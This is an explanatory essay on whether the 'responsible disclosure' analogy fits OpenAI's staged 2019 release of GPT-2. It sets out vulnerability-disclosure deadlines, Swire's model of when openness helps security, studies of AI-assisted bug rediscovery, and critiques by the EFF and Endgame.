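# The computer-security disclosure analogy and the offense-defense balance of publishing AI research

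## GPT-2's release and the comparison OpenAI drew

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that generates text by predicting one word after another. OpenAI, then a non-profit artificial intelligence laboratory, announced it on February 14, 2019. It released only a much smaller version of the model because it was concerned that people would use the full one to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the blog post announcing GPT-2, called this decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Responsible disclosure is a term from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw in a program commonly tell its maker first and the public later. The decision drew wide attention because AI researchers at the time were used to sharing their work openly, and people have continued to cite it in arguments over whether a developer should release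 a model.

### The model

Radford, Wu and colleagues described GPT-2 in a technical paper released with the post, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019). OpenAI built the model in four sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. Parameters are the numbers that change during training until the model's predictions fit its data, and their final values are the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model or retrain it for another purpose without asking the developer, and most of the dispute over GPT-2 was about who should have a copy.

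OpenAI collected the training data by following links posted on Reddit, keeping only those that had earned a little approval from other users. This yielded 8 million web pages, or 40 gigabytes of text. The model was trained only to predict the next word in a text from all the words before it. These were existing methods, and OpenAI called GPT-2 "a direct scale-up" of its earlier model GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and data. OpenAI knew that another laboratory with enough computing power could therefore follow the same recipe.

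The model's range was more surprising. Without training for any particular task, it could answer questions about a passage, summarize and translate to some degree, though specialized systems did better. It scored 70.7% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. The previous record was 63.7%, and humans scored above 92%. When a user supplied an opening, the model continued it, sometimes coherently for a page or more. OpenAI judged about half of the samples reasonable on subjects common in the training data, such as Brexit. The model did worse on technical subjects, and OpenAI also reported repetition, sudden changes of topic and physical impossibilities such as fires burning under water. After further training on Amazon reviews, called fine-tuning, the model could write product reviews for a chosen star rating.

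### What OpenAI published in February 2019

OpenAI published the paper, the smallest of the four models and the code for generating text with it. It held back the weights of the three larger models, the training code and the dataset. OpenAI named four possible malicious uses of systems like GPT-2: generating misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or faked posts on social media, and automating spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). It added that there might be others it could not anticipate.

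Journalists soon told the story more bluntly, as in The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). OpenAI had written, more tentatively, that it was withholding the trained model "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology". Its next sentence described the release of the small model and the paper as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", so read literally, the phrase refers to the release rather than the withholding.

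OpenAI brought up computer security once more near the end of the post, citing biotechnology and cybersecurity as fields with "active debates about responsible publication". It hoped that GPT-2 would serve as a case study for similar debates in AI. It did not go through the steps of vulnerability disclosure or explain how parts of its own decision corresponded to them.

OpenAI presented the decision as tentative. It was "not sure that it is the right decision today" and acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model and publish their own copy. It expected the decision to limit the number of organizations that could do so at first, and to give AI researchers more time to discuss the consequences. It set no date for releasing the larger models, and its only commitment about timing was to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months.

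### Staged release and the timeline

In May 2019 OpenAI updated the post and named two practices it had not named in February. One was staged release, which meant publishing a family of models over time, from least to most capable, with a review between steps. The other was "partnership-based sharing", in which OpenAI gave the two largest models to selected AI and security researchers while keeping them from the public. In the update, OpenAI wrote about publishing "responsibly" and did not repeat the phrase "responsible disclosure".

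OpenAI released the second-smallest model with the update. It thought this model was riskier than the smallest but much less risky than the largest, and believed many others could already train an equally capable one. It had also considered how much human help the models needed to produce coherent text, how soon others might publish equivalents, what signs of misuse it could find, and how much people wanted the models for good purposes. It admitted it was unsure about several of these.

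*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the full release sequence, which took nine months. OpenAI later found that its original parameter counts were wrong, so the small and medium models also appear in the literature with the original figures of 117 million (117M) and 345 million (345M).

| 2019 | Model released | Size as first reported | Published with it |
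|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124M | 117M | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355M | 345M | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training data, a simple detector of GPT-2 text |
| August | 774M | 762M | First version of the release report, a model contract for sharing AI models |
| November | 1.5B | 1.5B | A stronger detector, updated report |

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, as it had predicted others would, although nobody had yet released a full-size version. Four partner universities and institutes were studying the larger models. Researchers at one of them, Cornell, had shown people news stories written with GPT-2. In one group, 72% judged the stories credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked the better samples, as someone running a disinformation campaign might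 do. OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models. It still released the 774M model, but warned that misuse of it or a partner's findings could change the plan for the largest one.

When OpenAI released the 1.5B model in November, other developers had already released larger ones, so withholding it could no longer keep that level of capability from the public. OpenAI kept to its schedule to provide "a test case of a full staged release process". It reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but conceded that it could not be aware of every threat. The Cornell group had also found that people rated text from the largest model only slightly more credible than text from the 774M model, 6.91 against 6.72 on a ten-point scale, which made the last step look small. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that the nine-month process was meant to allow time to analyze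 risks between releases, time for researchers to reduce possible misuse, and time for the public to grow more suspicious of what it reads.

### The terms OpenAI borrowed

In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to break its security. For example, a mail program might mishandle a certain kind of attachment, so that opening one lets a stranger read the user's files. An exploit is code or a method that turns a vulnerability into a working attack, such as an attachment built to trigger this flaw. The vendor is the company or project that maintains the program and can issue a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. A flaw that attackers can use before the vendor has a patch is called a zero-day.

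Responsible disclosure is the older name, still common, for coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the vendor privately first and the public later, usually by a deadline. The alternative is full disclosure, publishing the vulnerability to everyone at once without waiting for a patch.

OpenAI left its readers to apply these terms to GPT-2. Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop the techniques behind such language models, did so the next day in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). He wrote that security researchers who find a flaw are expected to help others prepare before they publish the details, and perhaps an exploit. He compared a sudden release of GPT-2 to skipping that step, and was reluctant "to promote a norm that zero-day threats are OK in AI". On this view, a delay is useful because it warns people who might be harmed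 and gives them time to act.

### The 2018 report behind the comparison

The idea of borrowing from computer security was about a year old by then. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) had surveyed how criminals, states and others might turn AI to harmful ends. The report grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017 and had 26 authors. Three of them, Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, were also among the seven people who wrote the GPT-2 post. Brundage, the lead author, had since moved from Oxford to OpenAI, and according to Howard he was heavily involved in the decision about GPT-2.

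The third of the report's four main recommendations was to identify best practices in fields with "more mature methods for addressing dual-use concerns, such as computer security", and to use them in AI where they apply. Dual-use means usable for both good and harm. Brundage and colleagues then developed the recommendation in two ways that are easy to confuse.

They asked whether AI needs its own procedures for reporting vulnerabilities in AI systems. This would apply the computer-security practice almost literally. A researcher who found that a slightly altered image makes a classifier give the wrong answer would tell the developer before telling the world. Even here, they were unsure how far the practice would carry over, and they listed as an open question what the equivalent of "patching" would be for an AI system.

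They also asked whether researchers should sometimes withhold or delay findings that work as intended but that others could misuse. Their example was software that imitates a particular person's voice, which criminals could use for fraud and disinformation. They cited as a precedent the custom of keeping exploits for important systems private until developers have had time to fix the flaw. GPT-2 is an example of this kind of finding, because the text generator worked as intended and OpenAI was worried about the people who might use it.

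Much of what OpenAI did in 2019 has a precedent in this part of the report. Brundage and colleagues described openness as a scale from a vague description of a result, through an outline of the algorithm, to source code and trained models with tutorials. The less a developer shares, the more skill and computing power someone else needs to recreate the capability, which hinders both misuse and legitimate research. They noted that security researchers often publish a proof of concept, a demonstration that an attack is possible, instead of a fully working exploit. Publishing a paper with a small model is a similar compromise. Brundage and colleagues also proposed sharing hazardous capabilities only with organizations that meet certain criteria, much as OpenAI later did with its partners.

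The authors warned that concern about misuse should not become an excuse for more secrecy than the risk requires, for instance when the real motive is commercial. They said anyone who brings a practice such as responsible disclosure into AI should give their reasons publicly. They also doubted that limiting the spread of code could fully prevent malicious use, since some people would not comply and well-resourced attackers could steal what they wanted.

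### Two separate questions

OpenAI's comparison may not have been apt. Coordinated disclosure depends on a vendor who can act on a private warning and on a patch that removes the flaw. Neither had an obvious equivalent for a text generator whose misuse would harm newspaper readers, social media users and people with email accounts.

The other question is whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. Brundage and colleagues used the term offense-defense balance for the general contest between the two sides, and asked whether widespread use of AI-based defenses could tip it toward defense. Applied to a piece of knowledge, the term means how much that knowledge helps attackers compared with defenders. Howard immediately saw the difficulty with GPT-2. He wrote that releasing the model would bring malicious use sooner, while withholding it would leave the people affected with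 fewer defenses and less understanding of what they faced, and he could not decide which was worse.

Whether OpenAI was right to delay GPT-2's release is a separate question from whether a language model resembles a software flaw. OpenAI may have had good reason to delay even if the two are nothing alike. If they are closely alike, the case for delay still depends on what defenders can do with the time.

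## How vulnerability disclosure works and when it protects users

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is meant to get a patch to users before attackers learn of the flaw. Its success depends on how quickly the vendor and users act and whether attackers find the flaw in the meantime.

### From discovery to an installed patch

Project Zero, a Google team that searches for flaws in widely used software, reported five vulnerabilities to Oracle on August 10, 2026. They were in VirtualBox, Oracle's program for running one operating system inside another. Oracle fixed all five on September 15, 36 days later, and the first users received the patch that day. The dates come from *Reporting Transparency*, Project Zero's public log of its reports.

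A case like this starts when a researcher notices that a program mishandles some input and works out what an attacker could do with the mistake. The researcher then sends the vendor a private technical report on the flaw. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), issued by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with American, Japanese, Dutch and British partners, advises vendors to publish a policy telling researchers how to submit such reports.

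When a vendor does not answer, a researcher can turn to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports to vendors and manages the timing of publication. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the center's staff first try to verify the report and decide whether to take the case.

The vendor reproduces the flaw to confirm it, then writes and tests a patch. In its policy FAQ (2019, last updated July 2025), Project Zero recalled several first patches that were incomplete or introduced another vulnerability. If a vendor decides that a flaw is not worth fixing, Project Zero treats it as an ordinary bug and publishes the details. It thinks this practice has made vendors assess its reports more carefully.

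The next step is a public advisory, which describes the flaw and how users can get the patch or otherwise protect themselves. It usually carries a CVE number, an identifier from a shared catalog that lets everyone refer to the flaw by the same name. When CERT/CC manages a case, it typically shows the vendor and the researcher a draft a week or two before publication.

Users are still exposed until they install the patch. Willis (2025), announcing Project Zero's public log, called this delay the "patch gap" and described an earlier one that users never see, which arises because many products contain components from other suppliers. When a chip maker fixes its driver, each phone maker that uses the chip has to build the fix into its own update before any customer can install it. In April 2026 the developers of FreeType, a free font-drawing library that many products include, fixed a flaw on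 the day Project Zero reported it. The date on which the first user's device was protected is still listed as unknown in the log. The same is true for about four in five of the flaws reported in 2026 that vendors had fixed by early November.

### Why researchers set deadlines

A vendor has little reason to hurry if it alone decides when the public learns of a flaw. Project Zero's researchers had let vendors make that decision for more than a decade before the team existed. They found that many fixes took over six months and that vendors never fixed some flaws. The team therefore gave vendors 90 days, after which it would publish the details with or without a patch.

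By July 2025, Project Zero had applied the deadline to 2,131 vulnerabilities, and vendors had missed it for only 95. One vendor responded 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. This is fairly good evidence that deadlines work, but it comes from the team that set them, and vendors may have had other reasons to improve. Project Zero also acknowledged that some vendors prioritized its reports over those without a deadline, so part of the gain may have come from delaying other fixes.

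Full disclosure was another way to pressure vendors. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* explains that people who find flaws often feel they must publish them to force the vendor to act, and that what they publish often includes a working exploit. In October 2000, CERT/CC announced a compromise on Bugtraq, a mailing list where researchers discussed flaws. It would publish every vulnerability reported to it 45 days after the report, patched or not, with exceptions for unusual cases (CERT/CC, 2000).

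This did not satisfy people who wanted faster publication. The security specialist Alan Paller, quoted in Government Technology, objected that "the bad guys don't need 45 days", though he conceded that CERT/CC could not please both sides.

The older name for coordinated disclosure, "responsible disclosure", implies that anyone who publishes sooner is irresponsible, which supporters of full disclosure would reject. "Coordinated" describes the procedure without making that judgment. Usage still varies, and Project Zero uses "coordinated" only for arrangements in which the vendor chooses the disclosure date, and contrasts these with its own deadlines.

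### The deadlines in 2025 and 2026

Through 2025 and most of 2026, Project Zero followed a "90+30" rule. A vendor had 90 days to issue a patch. If it met that deadline, the team waited another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users could install the patch. A vendor that needed slightly longer could get up to 14 extra days.

On November 13, 2026, Project Zero dropped its 30-day wait after a patch and its deadline extension. It now publishes 90 days after reporting a flaw, whatever the vendor has done. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explained that attackers with AI models can work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so withholding the details after a patch no longer protects users who haven't installed it. Project Zero was also finding several vulnerabilities a week in products where it had once found a few a year, and could no longer negotiate over each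 one. The 90-day limit will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028.

The VirtualBox case shows the effect of these changes. Under the 90+30 rule, the details were due on October 15, a month after the patch. A flat 90-day limit would have delayed them until November 8, because Oracle had patched the bug quickly. A 30-day limit would have made them public on September 9, six days before the patch. About two-thirds of the 2026 reports that the log lists as fixed also took the vendor more than 30 days, so the new limits will protect users only if vendors become much faster.

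Silvanovich did not want to impose the 30-day limit immediately because vendors had told Project Zero that a sudden change would expose users to unfixed flaws. They also feared that developers would put Project Zero's reports ahead of more serious ones, or would stop trying to meet a deadline they thought impossible.

Three days later Anthropic, an AI company whose models find vulnerabilities in other people's software, announced a similar change. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's 90-day limit to 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, starting with reports made on or after January 1, 2027. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had not yet published some serious flaws whose 90 days had run out, and gave the software's maintainers another 30 days.

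The security company VulnCheck sets a longer limit of 120 days in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, which it revised in March 2026.

| Organization | Time allowed, as of December 2026 | Announced change |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days from the report, patched or not | 60 days from February 2, 2027; 30 days from January 3, 2028 |
| Anthropic | 90 days from the report; full technical details 45 days after a patch | From January 1, 2027: 30 or 45 days from the report, depending on severity; full details 30 days after a patch |
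| CERT/CC | 45 days from the report, patched or not | None |
| VulnCheck | 120 days for the vendor to issue a fix or an advisory | None |

Both Project Zero and Anthropic allow only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw, since secrecy then mainly keeps the victims uninformed.

Silvanovich argued that a flaw's severity should not affect the disclosure deadline, because attackers are no less likely to find a minor flaw than a serious one. Anthropic, however, gives vendors less time to fix serious flaws. This makes sense if the aim is to reduce total harm, since an attacker who finds a serious flaw before the deadline can do more damage. But publishing a serious flaw before it has a patch is also more dangerous, so severity alone does not determine how much time vendors should get.

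### Swire's model of secrecy and openness

All these rules assume that secrecy protects users for a while and then stops being worthwhile. Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on computer-security policy in the Clinton administration, tried to explain when secrecy helps at all. He started from two slogans that seemed to contradict each other, the programmers' "no security through obscurity" and the wartime "loose lips sink ships".

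*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an early draft of the model, uses the example of a leaf-covered pit on a path. The first intruder is likely to fall in. An intruder who escapes will walk around it next time, and may tell others where it is. The value of hiding the pit therefore depends on how often people attack, how much they learn from each attempt, and how easily they pass on what they learn. Swire combined these factors by asking how closely each attack resembles a first attack.

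Hackers can usually attack software repeatedly and learn from each failure. Swire imagined a program with twelve ways in, eleven of them booby-trapped so that the program freezes permanently. A soldier facing those odds would probably die. A hacker can buy another copy of the program and try the next way in, while others do the same elsewhere and post their results online. An army can keep its traps secret because an attack risks soldiers' lives and may leave nobody to report back, but a software company must expect someone to find the hidden flaw and tell others.

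The defenders differ too. An army knows who its soldiers are and can order them to change their defenses, but a company with millions of customers cannot quietly tell all of them how to repair a flaw. Swire pointed out that attackers would soon hear about the flaw as well, so trying to keep it secret would take a lot of work and achieve little.

Swire's 2004 article, summarized in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, uses a two-by-two table to show when disclosure helps security. One axis is how much disclosure helps attackers by revealing a weakness they would otherwise have missed. The other is how much it helps defenders by showing them how to fix the weakness and alerting more of them to it.

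| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Disclosure helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

Anyone can read the code of open-source software. Its supporters assume that attackers will find the flaws anyway and that more readers mean more people to repair them, so openness helps overall. Publishing a military plan mostly helps the enemy. Republishing information in the public domain, such as a street map, changes little because it is already widely available. Information sharing is the hard case, because disclosure greatly helps both defenders and attackers. If banks publish the details of a new fraud, they warn one another but also teach other criminals how to commit it.

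The effect of disclosing a vulnerability can change over time. Before a patch exists, publishing the details may give attackers a method and leave most users with nothing to install, much like revealing a military secret. Once most users have the patch, the details are of little use to attackers but can still help other developers avoid the same mistake. Coordinated disclosure delays publication until the flaw is closer to the second situation.

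Researchers disagree about whether to tell some defenders about a vulnerability before the public. CERT/CC may warn trusted experts and operators of critical infrastructure first, and VulnCheck may do the same for its customers. Project Zero generally refuses requests for early warning. It has seen early sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. Swire's argument suggests that private warnings work best when there are few defenders and the person warning them knows who they are.

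Swire did not put numbers on any of this. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) praised the paper but objected that defenders cannot easily estimate how much attackers learn from each attempt. A defender who guesses too low may wait for weeks, believing that attackers need that long. The post also questioned the assumption that attackers know about a flaw before it becomes public. Attackers trade information in an underground market, and outsiders cannot tell how well that market works. Swire agreed that attackers' learning was often hard to estimate.

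On the Full Disclosure mailing list, Fitzgerald (2004) complained in *Re* that the model oversimplified both the military and the open-source positions. The criticism seems fair when applied to the slogans, and Swire himself had said on the list that both were often wrong. The model still helps identify what two people disagree about. For instance, one may think attackers already know about the flaw, while the other doubts that defenders will use the information.

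### What attackers do after publication

Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared actual attacks on vulnerabilities disclosed in full with attacks on those disclosed in a more limited way. After full disclosure, the first attack was likely to come sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the possible targets. The total number of attacks did not change.

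The effect was larger when many other vulnerabilities became public at about the same time. Mitra and Ransbotham suggested that attackers may deliberately strike when security staff are busy. If so, the many reports that AI models now produce could make full disclosure more harmful than it was in 2015, though the older data alone are not enough to show this.

These results support giving the vendor a head start. An attack in the first week hits more unpatched computers than the same attack two months later, so timing matters even if the total number of attacks stays the same. As in other studies of this kind, the comparison is weakened because researchers chose which flaws to publish in full, and they may have chosen ones that would have attracted attackers anyway. The results also don't show how long the head start should be.

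Project Zero has argued that publishing an unpatched flaw once a deadline has passed does little harm. An attacker usually has to combine several flaws to take over a device, and the team typically publishes only one of them. Turning that flaw into a reliable attack takes skill and money, and anyone who has both could probably find another. A patch also tends to follow soon after a missed deadline.

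Both this and Mitra and Ransbotham's finding can be true, because Project Zero was describing a small number of flaws that vendors had already had three months to fix, whereas full disclosure gives vendors no time. But Project Zero's argument depends on exploits being difficult to build. Silvanovich wrote in 2026 that AI had greatly shortened the time attackers need to build an exploit from a patch. A detailed report gives attackers at least as much information as a patch does, so the argument is now weaker.

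### How often two parties find the same flaw

Deadlines also make sense only if attackers sometimes find a flaw that a researcher has already reported. If attackers never did, the vendor could safely take as long as it liked to fix the flaw, and if they usually found it within days, keeping it secret would protect almost nobody.

The risk of waiting depends on the rate of rediscovery. Suppose attackers have a hypothetical 10% chance of finding a particular flaw within a year, and are equally likely to find it at any time. The chance that they find it during a 90-day wait is then 1 − 0.9^(90/365), or about 2.6%. If the hypothetical yearly chance is 50%, the 90-day chance rises to about 16%, and shortening the wait to 30 days reduces it to about 5.5%. A person who thinks rediscovery is rare may therefore accept a long wait that looks reckless to someone who thinks it is common.

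The rate at which others find the same flaws also affects whether looking for them is worthwhile. A patch prevents attacks if attackers would soon have found the flaw. If nobody else would have found it, the patch prevents no attacks and can endanger people who do not install it, because attackers can study the patch to find the flaw.

Nobody can directly observe how often attackers rediscover flaws, since attackers do not announce what they have found. Project Zero wrote that it could not know for certain when an attacker had already found a flaw it had found, but that this happened often enough to influence its policy. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that rediscovery was becoming more common as models improved, but gave no figures. Both organizations see many reports and are well placed to notice rediscovery, but both were also defending a policy that depends on the claim.

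*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) took six flaws linked to Mythos, an Anthropic model known for finding vulnerabilities, and gave three other models three attempts at each. An attempt succeeded only if the model identified where the flaw was, what caused it, how an attacker could trigger it and what harm might follow. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 5 of 18 attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 in 1, and Kimi K2 in none. The successful attempts covered at most three of the six flaws.

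Models scored much higher on *HoF-Bench* (2026), a July test of ten models on 95 real vulnerabilities that AI had discovered. The best model found 65 in four passes, and all the models together found 84 when given some context about the code. Three cheaper models did better than the best one for less money, finding 70 in a combined twelve passes that cost $66, compared with $128 for the best model's four.

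The models were also inconsistent. When a model found a flaw in any of its four identical passes, 62% of the time it missed the same flaw in at least one other pass. A single failed search is therefore weak evidence that a flaw is hard to find, and an attacker can search again.

The two tests used different flaws and different models, so the difference between their results does not measure progress from May to July. The second test also used only flaws that AI had already found, which are probably easier for AI to find than most, so it does not show how often criminals rediscover flaws in general. It does suggest that when a researcher finds a flaw with an AI model, others can often find it with cheaper models. A long wait is hardest to defend for flaws of this kind.

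### When disclosure protects users

Publishing a flaw protects users only if someone can act on the information. The vendor usually issues a patch, but it can also temporarily disable the affected part of the program. Some flaws take much longer to fix. Project Zero waited 216 days before publishing Spectre and Meltdown, a group of flaws in computer processors, and Anthropic will negotiate longer deadlines for critical infrastructure and for flaws in technical standards. In such cases, publishing after a short deadline may only alert attackers to a weakness that nobody can yet remove.

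Users also need to install the fix before attackers exploit the flaw. Automatic updates make early publication much safer. A hospital that has to test each update before installing it stays exposed for longer, whether attackers learned of the flaw from an advisory or from the patch. For such users, a shorter disclosure deadline helps only if it also shortens the time from patch to installation.

Whether disclosure protects users also depends on what attackers already know. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, describes how Shapiro and Siegel reached a similar conclusion about information that might help terrorists. They found that the effect of publishing it depends on how likely the attackers are to have it already and how well the government can use openness to find and fix weaknesses. A flaw that attackers are already using should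 become public quickly, even without a patch, because users can at least disconnect the affected program or watch for signs of an attack. If attackers do not know of a flaw and nobody can fix it or guard against it, publishing the details mainly helps attackers, however long the researcher has waited.

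## Where GPT-2's release matched vulnerability disclosure and where it did not

Researchers who follow coordinated disclosure keep a flaw secret while the vendor prepares a patch. OpenAI did nearly the reverse with GPT-2, announcing on the first day what the model could do and then withholding the full model from the public for nine months. Both procedures delay full publication after a discovery, but they differ in who can use the delay and for what.

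| | Coordinated vulnerability disclosure | GPT-2 in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| What the discoverer has | A flaw in software, sometimes with an exploit | A text generator that worked as intended |
| Who hears first | The vendor, in private | The public heard about the model at once; research partners later got the larger versions early |
| Who can fix the problem | The vendor | No single organization |
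| What counts as a fix | A patch | Nothing complete, though detection and warier readers help |
| Length of the delay | Up to 45 days at CERT/CC, 90 at Project Zero | About nine months for the full model |
| What ends the delay | A patch or a deadline | OpenAI's own review of the risks |
| What the public knows meanwhile | Usually nothing | The paper, sample texts and the smaller models |

### A flaw and a tool

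A vulnerability has no good uses, but GPT-2 had many harmless ones. Users lose nothing they valued when a vendor removes a vulnerability, and honest people miss little while researchers keep it secret. OpenAI expected systems like GPT-2 to help with writing, translation, conversation and speech recognition, so withholding the model also held back useful applications. Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, regretted that tinkerers could not build new applications on GPT-2, though he thought the company had acted responsibly so far. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student who supported withholding the model, quoted him in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019).

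In security terms, GPT-2 was closer to an exploit than to a vulnerability, because it was a tool an attacker could use. The vulnerability it might exploit was readers' habit of assuming that fluent text comes from a person.

The February announcement also resembled a security advisory that warns users about a flaw without including a working exploit, because OpenAI described GPT-2 without releasing the large models. But an advisory also tells users how to protect themselves, usually by installing a patch. OpenAI could only tell the public to "become more skeptical of text they find online".

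The roles were different too. In security, the researcher who finds a flaw and the vendor who must repair it usually belong to different organizations, and the researcher's deadline puts pressure on the vendor. OpenAI built GPT-2, judged how dangerous it was and decided when to release it, much like a vendor that alone decides when the public learns of a flaw. Security researchers introduced deadlines to end that arrangement. Nobody could give OpenAI a deadline, but people who could build their own copies of the model put pressure on the company from outside.

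### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's objection

Later in February the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, told AI researchers to stop using the comparison to justify withholding their work. It objected that OpenAI had applied an established term to a different practice. Security researchers who practice responsible disclosure always intend the flaw to become public within a reasonable time, EFF wrote, whereas OpenAI had given no date or plan for releasing the full model. EFF took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model.

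EFF also pointed out that OpenAI had no vendor to approach. If machine-written news was dangerous, the weakness was in society as a whole, so society had to learn about the danger and find ways to detect such text or manage its effects. EFF thought no particular period of secrecy would reduce the risk. It expected the risk to grow as powerful institutions reproduced the model while most people still understood little about it. It concluded that the analogy was "broken in so many ways as to make it fundamentally useless".

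Critics also complained that OpenAI had published a short list of possible misuses without a detailed assessment, and that independent researchers could not study those risks without the model. A vendor who receives a vulnerability report can reproduce the flaw and decide whether the researcher is right, but in February 2019 most outsiders had to take OpenAI's word for what the largest model could do. Only a few journalists had tried it before the announcement.

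EFF wanted OpenAI to at least offer the full model to academic researchers. It also doubted that any single organization could objectively assess the social effects of its own work, and asked OpenAI to consult a wider group of researchers and policy experts before making such decisions.

### Why nobody could issue a patch

EFF was largely right that there was no vendor. The week after OpenAI's announcement, some security specialists at Endgame who were more sympathetic to OpenAI agreed, in Elastic's *Why we release our security research*, that there could be no patch. Endgame, a security company that joined Elastic later in 2019, had contributed to the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI.

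Endgame's researchers had released attack tools themselves. One used machine learning to alter malicious programs until an antivirus model no longer recognized them. They thought releasing it was acceptable because it attacked an imitation of commercial antivirus products, and criminals had easier ways to get past the real ones. They had also published the best defense they knew. The researchers also released EMBER, a dataset and antivirus model. It could show attackers how a modern detector worked, but they decided that its value to defenders outweighed that risk.

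They were more worried about models that produce convincing text, images or sound. They wrote that such models enable "attacks on human perception", which no software patch can stop. Teaching people to distrust links and Facebook posts is slow, and new internet users keep arriving "unpatched".

Endgame's researchers still recommended responsible disclosure practices, including early notice to the people affected and generous time before publication. They also wanted a way for authors to submit a possibly dangerous model for review. If the reviewers agreed that it was dangerous, the authors would have to publish a report that included a strategy for reducing the harm. The researchers thought governments could rebuild GPT-2 anyway, but they did not want every "script kiddie" (an unskilled attacker who relies on other people's tools) online to have it.

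These views are hard to combine. If there will always be people who have not learned to doubt what they read, early notice and a long delay will never protect everyone, and the argument seems to support withholding the model permanently. It supports a temporary delay only if enough people learn during that time to make attacks noticeably less successful.

Shevlane and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explained why this kind of learning is slow. They described a case in which criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive by phone. The fraud worked because people recognize one another by voice, and that habit is too useful to give up. A vendor can often fix code within weeks and send the fix to users automatically, but nobody can do the same for the way people recognize a colleague. Written text raises the same problem, because readers who learn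 to distrust more of what they see may also stop believing true things.

Zelikman considered possible fixes for social media and forums full of machine-written posts. Sites could verify every user, but that would end anonymity, and Twitter had verified only about 0.1% of its users at the time. If sites verified people but still let them post anonymously, some people would sell their accounts. Users could instead listen only to people they trusted, but Zelikman thought this would create echo chambers and could not work for a large forum. All of these changes would make the sites worse for honest users, while a good software patch leaves the rest of a program working as before.

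EFF's point is weaker for some of the misuses that OpenAI feared. Spam and phishing reach their victims through email providers, and faked posts spread through social media companies. These companies can filter messages or close accounts for millions of people, so OpenAI could have warned them privately, much as a researcher warns a vendor. The companies could not have removed the underlying weakness or controlled a misleading article on someone's own website.

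Security researchers have some experience with problems that, like the misuse of GPT-2, have no easy fix. In 2003 the security researcher Matt Blaze published a way to work out a large building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, Blaze knew of no fully effective remedy except replacing the locks with a system that had no master key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Researchers who are used to software may therefore underestimate the harm of publishing when a fix is expensive, and the locksmiths' complaint would apply even more strongly to a weakness that nobody knows how to fix.

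CERT/CC extends its 45-day deadline when a fix requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. It gives this extra time to people who are working on a particular change. OpenAI could not point to anyone with a comparable task or estimate when they would finish, so the exception offers little support for a long delay in releasing GPT-2.

### A delay without a deadline

EFF's complaint about the missing date was accurate in February, when OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. The staged release OpenAI announced in May had no dates either. In August OpenAI planned to release the full model "in a few months", and in November it released the weights and code, so anyone could run or retrain the model. OpenAI had published only part of the training data, which made it harder to repeat the training exactly, but using the model didn't require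 the data. OpenAI thus met the requirement of eventual publication, although it had not committed to this when it first used the phrase "responsible disclosure".

CERT/CC normally publishes a flaw after 45 days, even if the vendor has not responded. OpenAI's February policy included no commitment to release the larger models, so they would have stayed private until OpenAI decided otherwise. The August plan was closer to a deadline, but OpenAI warned that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774M model could change it.

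Evidence of misuse would have had opposite effects in the two procedures. CERT/CC is likely to publish a flaw sooner if attackers are already using it, which is reasonable because they already have it. OpenAI might have held back the full GPT-2 model for longer if people had misused the smaller 774M model. That would also have been reasonable, because those people might have misused the full model too, and they did not yet have it.

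Aaron Gokaslan, a master's student at Brown University, thought the delay was too long by security standards. He told Shevlane and Dafoe in an interview that researchers often wait only about a month before they publish a software vulnerability. CERT/CC and Project Zero set longer limits, but OpenAI's nine-month delay exceeded those too. It was three times Project Zero's 90-day limit and longer than that team's exceptional 216-day wait over Spectre and Meltdown.

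A month or two is a sensible wait before disclosing many software flaws because vendors can often write a patch in that time. Nobody had a similar estimate of how long readers, companies or governments would need to prepare for GPT-2, so the comparison with software could not show either that OpenAI's nine-month wait was too long or that it was long enough.

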